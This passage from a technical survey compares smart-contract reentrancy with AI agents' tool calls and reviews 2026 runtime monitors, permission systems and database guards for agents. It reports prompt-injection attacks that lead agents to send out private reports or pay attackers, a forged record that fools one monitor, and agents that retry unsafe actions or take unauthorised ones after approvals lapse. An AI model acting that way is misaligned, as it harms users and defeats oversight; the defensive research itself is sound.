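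Strictly speaking, the new version has no callbacks of this kind, because the first call ends before the model runs again. But the operation is still unfinished, and its data can change in the meantime. The announcement of the draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a server that sends the client the question "Delete 3 files?" with an encoded record of which files it means, which the client returns with the answer. Somebody could edit one of those files before the user replies.

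A client could also send the same note back twice. The specification recommends giving each note a short expiry time and tying it to one user and one request, but warns that these measures don't guarantee single use. Where single use matters, the server must enforce it. The redesign removed the callback, but developers still have to deal with stale data and repeated actions, as in the four studies.

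### AGNT2's rule against recursive calls

Agents can also call other agents, which may call the first one back. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain on which agents hire and pay each other. An agent could combine several calls into a group that succeeds or fails as a whole. The system would block recursive calls within such a group unless the group's plan explicitly allowed them and stated when the recursion must end.

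Sirer proposed much the same default for Ethereum in 2016. Under AGNT2's rule, a verifier could ignore every callback that a plan did not declare. It would still need to check the declared ones, even with a limit on how often they repeat, because a single callback was enough to lose money in the contract in the first section.

The rule is stated in two sentences in an appendix, without a proof or a test, and Ruan and Zhang say that the layer that would enforce it has no prototype. They have built and tested other parts of the system, including software that connects existing agents to it and a contract that holds a group's payments and allows a refund if the group fails.

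A provision in the same appendix is relevant to read-only reentrancy. The system would keep a group's intermediate results unreadable until the whole group succeeded, so a lender could not act on a value from a half-finished operation. This would protect only data on that blockchain. If an agent sent an email or deleted a file as part of a group that later failed, the system could return the payment but not undo the action.

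### Contracts and agents compared

| | Contract on Ethereum | Agent calling tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the state in the meantime? | The called code, by calling back | Usually a third party, or the web page the agent is using |
| Who controls the timing? | The attacker, exactly | Nobody fully, and the gap may last seconds |
| Does a failure undo earlier steps? | Yes, when the whole transaction reverts | Usually not, and restoring a checkpoint resets only the agent |
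| Is the caller's code fixed? | Yes | No, a model chooses the calls each time |
| Are all functions and state known? | The contract's own are | The agent's tools are listed, but others can change the same data by different means |

Agents' tool calls on shared state most resemble reentrancy in the damage they cause. Suppose a company wants an account never to fall below 50, and the account holds 100. An agent reads the balance and decides it can pay out 40. While the model is still working, another program also pays out 40, leaving 60. The agent then makes its payment, leaving 20. If the two had run one after the other, the second would have read a balance of 60 and refused to pay.

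The overlapping operations produced a state that they could not have reached separately, which is the third part of Ressi and colleagues' definition of reentrancy. The first part is missing because the agent never handed control to an attacker's code. Agents have more in common with contracts on the Internet Computer, which handle other requests while they wait for a reply, than with contracts on Ethereum.

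This difference limits what can be proved about the agent. Reitwiessner's induction works because outside code can reach a contract's stored data only through the contract's own functions. The company's account, however, can change without going through the agent. A verifier would have to allow for any balance after each step, and the rule about 50 would fail at once. The rule could hold if the bank itself refused any payment that broke it, which is the idea behind checks at the moment a tool writes.

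The inability to undo a tool call matters just as much. Uniswap v2 can send tokens out before receiving payment because its final check reverses the whole transaction if the payment falls short. If an agent sends an email and then finds that a condition was broken, it cannot take the email back.

### Whether this is an old problem

Engineers of distributed systems have long known that an error message doesn't prove an operation failed, and Mansoor and colleagues see their results as confirming this. Jiang and colleagues trace the browser problem to a well-known flaw in Unix, in which a program checks a file by name and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The standard fixes are to combine the check and the use, to keep a reference to the file itself and not just its name, and to run any remaining check shortly before the action.

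Lilienthal and Hong object that these fixes assume a fixed path through a program. A programmer can put a lock around the lines that check a balance and make a payment. An agent chooses its steps for each request, so nobody knows beforehand where the lock should begin and end. If a lock covered the agent's whole task, other people might have to wait while the model worked, and for much longer if it got stuck.

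Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveys 39 papers and describes the fault more broadly as "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". This includes clients that check a tool's description when they first connect and then trust the tool on every later call. Uniswap v1 had a similar problem, because its proof assumed a well-behaved token while anyone could add another kind. Rashidi criticizes researchers for studying this kind of misplaced trust separately from stale data, and suggests that checking again just before use could help with both. But rechecking a tool's description would not detect a change in the tool's behavior if the description stayed the same.

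The experiments so far favour the older view. The defences with the largest effects were ordinary software outside the model, such as a check just before a click or a list of used approvals. Asking the model to be careful did almost nothing in either study that tried it. A model's unpredictability also need not be a major obstacle to verifying the service. Contract verifiers have always assumed that strangers may call any public function, in any order and with any inputs, and a bank could assume the same of an agent.

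The newer view is right about intentions. A bank that receives two valid requests for $500 cannot tell whether the customer wanted two payments. An ordinary program can mark the second request as a retry because its code determines when it retries. After a restore, an agent may have no record of the first request, in which case the model has no basis for marking the second as a retry.

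## Checking an agent's sequence of tool calls against a formal policy

An agent restored from a checkpoint may have no record of its first payment, but a program that sits between the agent and its tools can keep one and compare each new tool call with earlier calls. This is a form of runtime verification, which checks a system's recorded or live events against a formal property but does not prove that the property holds in every possible run. In 2026, researchers tried runtime verification on recorded agent runs, and two groups combined such checks with proofs.

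### Why a rule about one call is not enough

Suppose a company lets an agent delete a file only after a manager has approved deleting that file. In one run, the manager approves deleting file 7 and the agent deletes it. In another, the manager approves deleting file 8 but the agent deletes file 7. Only the second run breaks the policy, but the last call is the same in both. A rule that checks only that call must allow both runs or forbid both.

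A flag meaning "the manager has approved something" doesn't help, because it is on in both runs. The checker has to remember which files the manager approved. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can state the policy directly:

□ ∀o. (delete(o) → ◆ approved(o))

The square means "always", ∀o means "for every object o", and the diamond means "at some time up to now". In words, whenever the agent deletes an object, someone has already approved its deletion.

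Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this form in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They write that most existing safeguards check only the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier, for example by capping the size of a payment or listing the tools an agent may use. Two earlier systems, AgentSpec and Progent, give developers languages for writing such rules. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that AgentSpec supports some rules about history, and that a programmer could write any of these checks by hand. They favor temporal logic because people can read and reuse the policy, and an existing program can check it.

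This formula doesn't limit how many times an approval can be used. Once the manager has approved deleting file 7, the agent may delete it any number of times. That hardly matters for a file, but under the same kind of rule, one approval of a $500 payment would also allow the agent to make the payment twice.

### Recorded runs and five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, to check agent runs that other researchers had recorded. They did not run any agents themselves. Their five rules require approval before the agent deletes or cancels something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes the settings of a device or system.

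Some of the recordings came from AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks from the previous section, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. In the attacked runs, the data that the agent read contained malicious instructions. The other recordings came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which each tool call looks ordinary until the last one does the harm.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
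|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The results varied greatly with the type of task. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could be used to select runs for a person to review but are too imprecise to block calls automatically.

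Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly, but all four monitors worked from the same list of events. The researchers' program made such lists by searching tool names for keywords. It treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but "ack" also appears in "slack". The program therefore counted 595 calls that added people to Slack or removed them as approvals, which kept the rules from flagging violations for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

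### Records without approvals or times

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recordings. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so the right-hand side of the formula is never true, and the rule reduces to "the agent must never delete anything". Earlier events in the run then have no effect on the result, and they acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would work equally well.

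AgentDojo's runs could not have contained approvals, because the user sends only one message, at the start. In STAC the user speaks more often, but gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. For comparison, the researchers examined τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before such a change. Recording approvals is therefore practical, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

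The general rules also used a weaker test than the formula above. They accepted any earlier approval in the same run, whatever it was for. In one STAC attack, the agent searched a database, read from it, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion`, and then deleted something. The rule allowed the deletion because the `confirm_for_deletion` call counted as approval, even though the agent had made that call itself.

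None of the attack collections records the time of each call, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". The researchers tested MonPoly on a log they wrote themselves. It accepted an export made 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after.

A check on a sequence of calls is only as good as the history it reads. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve fields for each event:

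| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Time and session | `timestamp`, `session_id` |
| Who did what | `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` |
| Origin of the data and trust in it | `source`, `trust_domain` |
| Permission | `approval_id` |
| Effect | `state_before`, `state_after` |

The attack collections include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. The researchers say the remaining fields would be easy to record, because the software has all of them when it makes the call. That seems optimistic for the two state fields. An agent's software may not be able to see the state of an outside service, and a balance it reads before making a payment can change before the payment arrives. The researchers also point out that an approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

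### History that an attacker can write

Some recordings did include the recipient of a payment, which allowed a more precise rule: flag a payment only if the recipient's account had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier data. In AgentDojo's banking runs, this rule reduced the number of harmless runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25 (44% to 24%), but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%.

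Kekatos and colleagues also report a highly significant drop in false alarms across runs by other models, with no run changing the other way. The new rule flags only payments that the old one also flagged, so no run could have gained a false alarm, and only the size of the drop is informative.

The precise rule created a new weakness, since an attacker may be able to add to the history it checks. The researchers inserted a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker's account. In 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs, the rule then treated the account as known. They fixed this by accepting an account only if it came in the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the forged lines worked. Results on unaltered runs stayed the same, so ordinary test data could not have shown which version was safe. Even the corrected rule fails if the attacker controls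 the service that answers the lookup.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses approvals that never expire by limiting how many times an agent can use each permission. Every call must fit both the user's permissions and a separate list set by the application. A program written in Lean checks the call and deducts it from the limits before the tool runs, and the deduction stands even if the tool then fails. With a limit of one, an agent cannot repeat a payment after losing the reply, but it also cannot try again after a real failure.

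Limits on how many times a permission can be used make permissions hard to change. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete A once, and a second lets it delete B once. Agenra searches the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent now deletes B first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete A, although the original policy allowed both deletions in that order.

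| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Allowed | Second deletion refused |
| A or B once; A once | Deletion of B refused | Allowed |

In the second row, deleting A uses up the wider permission, so no permission is left for B. A change that appears only to add a permission has blocked a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one.

The central theorem gives conditions under which a change preserves every sequence of calls that worked before:

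Adm(old) ⊆ Adm(new),

where Adm is the set of call sequences that the monitor admits. The proof covers raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never apply to the same action. For other changes, a program proposes a relation between the old and new usage counts. Lean then checks that any call allowed under the old permissions is also allowed under the new ones and leaves the counts related in the same way. By induction, the result holds for sequences of any length, much as an invariant holds after any number of calls to a contract.

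A change covered by this theorem can still be unsafe. In the researchers' example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. Raising that limit to two preserves everything that worked before but also allows a second email. Separate proofs show that the agent stays within each permission's limit and that each approval covers one exact call. A policy can also require the email's text to come from the tool that removes private fields, and a Lean proof shows that the monitor blocks any email whose text comes from elsewhere.

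These proofs work because they concern counts that only Agenra updates. Agenra can limit the number of emails sent through it, but it could not guarantee the minimum balance in the previous section's example, because other programs use the same account.

The proofs also assume that calls happen one at a time. Agenra ensures this with its own version of a reentrancy guard, a lock that stays closed until Agenra has processed the result of each call.

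Much of the system remains outside the proofs. Users have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools. They also have to trust the developer's description of each tool, the labels that mark data as private, and the reviewer who grants approvals.

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to permissions. The checks approved all 21 that preserved every required sequence and none of the 30 that did not. The checks also approved a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised the free limit from five messages to ten. But Dyad gives users their quota back when a message fails, and Agenra does not, so that result covers only successful messages.

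The trials with live agents were less favourable. Planted instructions led an unguarded agent using the model Qwen to email the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one using Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra prevented all of these emails, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, the two agents completed only 5 and 10 of their 20 tasks, with or without a guard.

When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, Agenra allowed five that the handwritten guard rejected, because the policy did not yet specify where the text of an email had to come from. They added that requirement, but the new policy still accepts text supplied by an attacker if the agent has first passed it through the tool that removes private fields. A further rule fixes this, but the reported results do not use it. The monitor enforced both policies correctly, but both were too weak.

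### Soteria: checking a plan before the first call

Agenra checks one call at a time, so an agent may discover halfway through a task that it cannot finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan first, in a small programming language with branches for different results. Dafny, the verifier that Cassez and colleagues used for token contracts, checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It tries to prove that every call meets the tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

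One of the policies, for an airline's customer service, is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it. As a formula, for every cancellation c there must be a check c′ such that

c′ ≺ c, and c′ concerns the same reservation, and c′ returned "true",

where ≺ means "happened before". The verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path. At the end of the path, it tests whether every cancellation in the log has such a check before it. In the paper's example, the plan looks up the reservation, finds that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because the log contains no check for flown flights. The model receives an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times.

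An agent may still depart from its plan, or fail to produce one that passes, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks every actual call against the same rules and blocks any violation. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan for another way forward.

The rule about flown flights has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It requires an earlier check that returned "true", so if the first flight departs between that check and the cancellation, the sequence still satisfies the formula even though the answer is no longer true. Closing the gap requires a check when the tool writes, which another system, ShiftGuard, does.

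He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. They compared it with several other safeguards, including AgentSpec, and translated their rules into AgentSpec's format for that comparison. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, here involving files, documents and a computer terminal.

| Tasks | Completed with no guard | Completed without a violation: no guard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
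|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria's agents committed no violations with any model, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers counted violations of the same written rules that the monitor enforces. They conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off", which fits the first two rows. On Toolathlon, however, preventing violations reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30.2% without a guard to 18.6% with Soteria.

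The proofs also seem to have contributed less to safety than the monitor. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plans reduced violations from 27 to 24 and left the share of tasks completed without a violation at 32%. Dividing plans into reusable pieces reduced violations to 22 and raised the share to 38%. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and raised the share to 62%. The researchers did not try the monitor with unverified plans, so it is unclear how much the proofs add once a monitor is in place.

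Another reason for caution is a repeat of the airline test with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and fewer attempts at each plan. Over five runs, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference too small to show that either performs better.

### What the proofs assume about tools

Agenra and Soteria both depend on descriptions of the tools, as the Uniswap v1 proof depended on a well-behaved token. Hirai's 2016 proof about the Deed contract assumed much less.

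| Proof | Assumption about outside code | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hirai's Deed proof | It cannot write directly to the contract's storage | Ethereum prevents such writes |
| Agenra | Each tool has only the effects that the developer declared | The monitor may allow a forbidden action |
| Soteria | Each tool's result fits its contract | Soteria stops the run if the result reveals the mismatch |

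Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrated the danger in the second row. They registered a tool that deleted several objects but declared fewer deletions, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

Soteria's verifier lets a tool return any value that its contract permits, which is a limited form of havoc. The monitor then compares the actual result with the contract, so Soteria tests part of its assumption during every run. Uniswap v1 had no such test for new tokens. But a tool's contract covers only its inputs and outputs, so a tool that returns the right confirmation and also deletes a file will pass the monitor's check.

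Contract verifiers can assume the worst about unknown external code because they usually aim to protect records that only the contract can change. A verifier for agents cannot simply do the same with tools. An agent's policy is often meant to limit what happens in other systems, so the verifier has to trust those systems to some extent. If it assumed that a tool for reading files might also delete them, a policy against deletion would have to forbid every call to that tool.

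### The difficulty of writing rules, and the cost of blocking

Someone also has to turn a company's written policy into formulas. For Soteria, a language model wrote the first version and the researchers corrected it, which took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 98 rules in all. They found more mistakes and omissions later, while auditing the test results.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The benchmark covers descriptions of planning problems, not safety rules, but the difficulty is similar. A translation can be grammatically correct and still mean the wrong thing, as Hirai's reversed inequality did in 2016.

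The survey also describes a "verifier tax". In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a call was blocked, the agents often found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their collection and note that it rests on a single study.

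The tests of Soteria give it some support. With Opus on the retail tasks, all three other safeguards lowered the share of tasks completed without a violation, with AgentSpec reducing it from 46.5% to 37.7%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec raised it slightly. A safeguard that only refuses calls can therefore raise or lower that share, perhaps depending on whether the agent can find a permitted alternative.

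The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each comes from only one or two studies in narrow fields. The researchers also missed ten eligible studies in their May search, which they found when they repeated it in September.

### What developers check in practice

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, call a language model and act on the reply. It covers the checks around the model, whereas Agenra and Soteria check the tool calls that follow.

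A call to a model can be treated as a Hoare triple {P} c {Q}, where P is the precondition, c is the call and Q is the postcondition. For ordinary code, a verifier can sometimes prove Q. A model's reply comes with no such guarantee, so the surrounding program has to check Q.

The researchers gave an AI system a description of each call's purpose, but not the code, and had it list the conditions the program should check. A second AI system separately listed the conditions the code enforced, and people then reviewed the results. Of the 496 places, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of those the researchers could assess enforced all the expected conditions. The typical place enforced a third of them. Other analysts might have listed somewhat different conditions, but that would not explain such a large gap.

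Most of the checks test the form of a reply, such as whether the program can read it, and few test its meaning, such as whether the agent may use the chosen tool. Some permission checks are easy to pass by accident. Gemini CLI has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call. In Skyvern, another agent, a policy check correctly refused a click, but the code that performed the click never read the decision.

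Weng and colleagues found 1,697 missing checks and judged that 114 of them could let a harmful reply take effect. These 114 amounted to 60 distinct faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of those faults. A small change to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely fixed 23 of the faults.

Approvals are also more common in working software than in the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues replayed. Weng and colleagues found that 27 of the 40 agents had at least one check that a model's output had to pass before the program used it. The coding agent Cline, for example, asks the user to approve tool calls.

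## Checking safety conditions at the moment a tool writes

An airline agent may confirm that a customer has not flown yet and still cancel the booking too late, if the first flight leaves before the cancellation takes effect. Some defences only shorten the gap between the check and the change, such as Lilienthal and Hong's, which fuses two tools into one. A service can close the gap by testing the condition and making the change in a single operation, but someone still has to decide what the service should test.

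In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed ACRFence, used a test system called ShiftGuard to compare three answers. Their paper is the most direct published test of whether checks like a contract's invariants also work for agents' tool calls.

### Three guards and three kinds of change

In their example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot, which makes that copy of the data the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17, and the number rises with each edit. While the model plans its action, another program changes something.

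A guard is a check that the database makes as part of the write. A global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, and a version guard blocks it if the record's version number has changed. A condition guard blocks it only if the stated safety condition is no longer true.

| Change before the promotion | Still safe to promote? | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
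|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes; version becomes 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another program logs a note elsewhere; version stays 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

For a condition guard, a developer has to list the facts that make each operation safe. Here they are

validation passed ∧ not yet promoted ∧ policy allows it ∧ data intact.

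In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an update can include such a condition, and the database changes the record only if the condition is true at that moment. Like the strong invariants in Certora's prover, this ties a condition to a particular point in the program. But the database only tests the condition each time, without any advance proof that it will hold.

### What the guards blocked

The researchers wrote conditions for sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone an approved role. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, proposed 3,456 actions. The researchers saved these actions and replayed the same set under every guard.

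The first version, from September 2026, used only a simulator. A later revision ran the same operations on a PostgreSQL database and added scripted trials in which another program made its change at the worst possible moment. Each method went through 3,520 of these trials.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
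| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Most of these figures follow from the design of the test. A dangerous change arrived in 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%), and unguarded writes were unsafe in all of those trials. The version guard blocked writes after exactly the 80% of harmless changes that raised the record's version number. It would block far fewer actions in a system where people seldom make harmless edits.

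Safe completion also includes 700 trials in which the guard stopped the agent but the other program left the record in a valid final state. Without those trials, the three guards' figures are 9.1%, 18.2% and 54.5%. The condition guard's 54.5% covers every trial in which acting was safe, so it allowed all the safe writes and none of the unsafe ones. Replaying the models' own proposals ranked the guards the same way, with safe completion at 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3%.

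When another program always acted between the check and the write, a separate check just before the write was no better than no check. When other programs made their changes at random times, writes with this check were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66.0% for writes with no check in one busy setting. A separate check therefore prevents nearly all accidents, but it fails against someone who controls the timing, as an attacker on Ethereum does.

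The condition guard was also fast, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds, against 0.22 for an unguarded write. The researchers also tried a lock that, much like a reentrancy guard, made other programs wait until the agent's check and write were complete. It took 0.52 milliseconds and raised safe completion to 89.8%, because it delayed many of the dangerous changes until the agent's write was done.

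The models' stated confidence was useless for spotting unsafe actions. In the simulator, 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands.

### Dangers outside the stated conditions

The condition guard's perfect record applies only to dangers the researchers had written into the conditions. They also tested five dangers they had left out, and the guard let all five through in every trial.

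| Danger that arises before the write | Condition guard | Version guard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Allows | Blocks |
| The approval for a new role expires | Allows | Blocks |
| Another program starts replacing the same credential | Allows | Blocks |
| A job starts using the file that the agent is about to delete | Allows | Allows |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Allows | Allows |

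The version guard caught the first three changes because it blocks every change to the agent's own record. This favors the cruder guard, since it protects against dangers the developer forgot. Even the global guard missed the last two changes, because they were in other tables that the test system's counter did not cover.

Leaving a fact out of a condition has the same effect as reading it from an outdated copy. Without its policy clause, the condition guard allowed unsafe writes in 8.0% of decisions on the models' proposals. In the scripted trials, a guard that read the policy from an outdated copy missed every policy change that a guard with no policy clause missed.

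Zheng and colleagues then tried to fix the file deletion. The original condition covered only the file's own record, so they added a test that no job in the separate reference table was using the file. The added test stopped the deletion if a reference already existed. But it failed in all 100 trials in which another program was in the middle of adding one, because PostgreSQL can evaluate the test on a snapshot of the data taken before the new reference was saved.

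The repair that worked made both programs lock the file's record first. The deletion program then waited for the other to finish, found the new reference and stopped. Unsafe deletions fell to zero, while the median deletion time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. It is harder to ensure that every program that adds references uses the same lock. GMX, for example, lost money because its guard locked one contract but left another open.

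### Version numbers supplied by a model

Some web services have callers send back the version number they read. If the model fills in that number, it may get it wrong. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 but the model writes 18. If validation then fails and the record moves to version 18, the version guard allows the promotion because the numbers match.

Errors of this kind let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions on the saved proposals. They all came from Phi-4-mini, which wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. In a separate run with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 1.1%. When the software running the model recorded the number instead, no unsafe writes got through.

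The message an agent receives after a block also affects what it does next. In one experiment, every blocked action had become unsafe, so the agent should not have tried it again. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. A condition guard can provide that explanation, whereas a version guard detects only that something changed.

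### Refund limits and shared budgets

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for agents that wait a long time before acting. Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. A new limit of £90 changes the policy record but still permits the refund, while a limit of £50 rules it out. The paper's system, ATR, records which facts a pending action depends on and rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. It then keeps the action, updates minor details such as a customer's name, asks for a new plan, or blocks the action.

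ATR gave the right answer in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated just 15 cases, and developers had written both the conditions and the right answers. The result shows that the program follows its rules, but not that anyone can write complete rules for a real business.

Another of their experiments shows how a guard can miss a change to data stored outside the record it checks. After ATR approved a refund, someone lowered the policy's refund limit, which was stored separately from the order, so the refund was no longer allowed. The order database checked only the order's version and issued the refund in all 100 repeats. When it also checked the policy's version, it refused every time. ShiftGuard's trials had a similar weakness. With authorization in a separate service, 9.1% of writes were unsafe because someone withdrew permission after the check.

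Two actions can also conflict without touching the same account. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both read the total as 9 and conclude that the transfer is allowed, so the team spends 11. A version check on the two accounts would miss this conflict because each agent draws on a different account.

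Peng and Wu require every result to match what the operations could produce if they ran one at a time in some order, with each decision correct just before its action takes effect. This is close to the third part of Ressi and colleagues' definition of reentrancy, restated as a requirement. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, requires developers to declare which shared quantities each policy reads and each action changes. It keeps those quantities protected between the policy check and the completion of the action.

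In one test, 256 transfers were attempted against a budget with room for 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. Cedar, a policy engine that in this test evaluated each request using the figures supplied with it, allowed about 81. MasuGate also avoided violations in a scripted simulation of a purchasing process, which did not use a language model, while two governance tools for agents approved purchases based on outdated budget or stock figures.

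Human approval makes the gap between check and write much longer. A manager may approve a purchase after another team has spent the money. Rechecking the budget before the write prevents overspending but can waste the approval. In a test with many competing transfers, rechecking invalidated every pending approval. Reserving the money until the manager decided preserved them all, though other spending from the same budget might then be refused.

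Peng and Wu acknowledge that their guarantee covers only changes that go through MasuGate. If a maintenance script edits the budget directly, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Approvals withdrawn or used twice

An approval may also change before the write. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment just before someone withdraws the deployment's only approval. A check of the software's version still passes because the software has not changed.

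Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed valid after the facts had changed. With OpenClaw, for example, a user could approve a script and someone could rewrite it before it ran. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product did, so a guard that looked only for changes would have missed them.

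A guard can also fail if it checks each fact separately. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval B for that version but later withdraws it. If the guard checks whether any approval is live and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass, because A is live and B names version 8. But no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires all the facts to belong to the same approval.

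Proofs checked in Lean show that, in the model, the design never permits an unauthorised write if every write passes through the guard, the check and the write happen in a single step, and the policy lists every relevant fact. The proofs don't cover the Python programs that implement the design.

The guard is still necessary with capable models. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs in which an approval or another condition lapsed without notice. When it received a notice of the change, it did so once.

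An approval may also remain valid for too many actions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The system issues a single-use permission and the payment succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again and receives a fresh permission, so it can pay twice while using each permission only once.

Across 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of cases, and 58.0% when the acknowledgement was lost. The researchers' system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each confirmation and the action it covers. A repeated request leads back to that record instead of creating a new permission. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the permission.

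Such a record would still exist after an operator restored an agent from a checkpoint. But the system has to recognise a reworded request as the same action. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### Wrong descriptions of tools

Even a lasting record gives no protection if the system relies on a wrong description of what a tool does. With correct descriptions, CapLease and the authority check in front of it allowed no unsafe action in 9,584 security cases. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of the cases became unsafe. Signing the description would not help, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered the description since it was signed.

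*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a system that gives agents some of Ethereum's all-or-nothing protection. The system groups related tool calls and handles each one according to whether it can be undone. For a holiday booking, it reserves the flight and hotel immediately and cancels them if a later step fails, but it holds back the confirmation email until the whole group has succeeded.

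In tests, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out, while restoring a checkpoint and retrying let 200 through. When the researchers mislabeled the email tool, Atomix let 300 through.

### What the outside service has to provide

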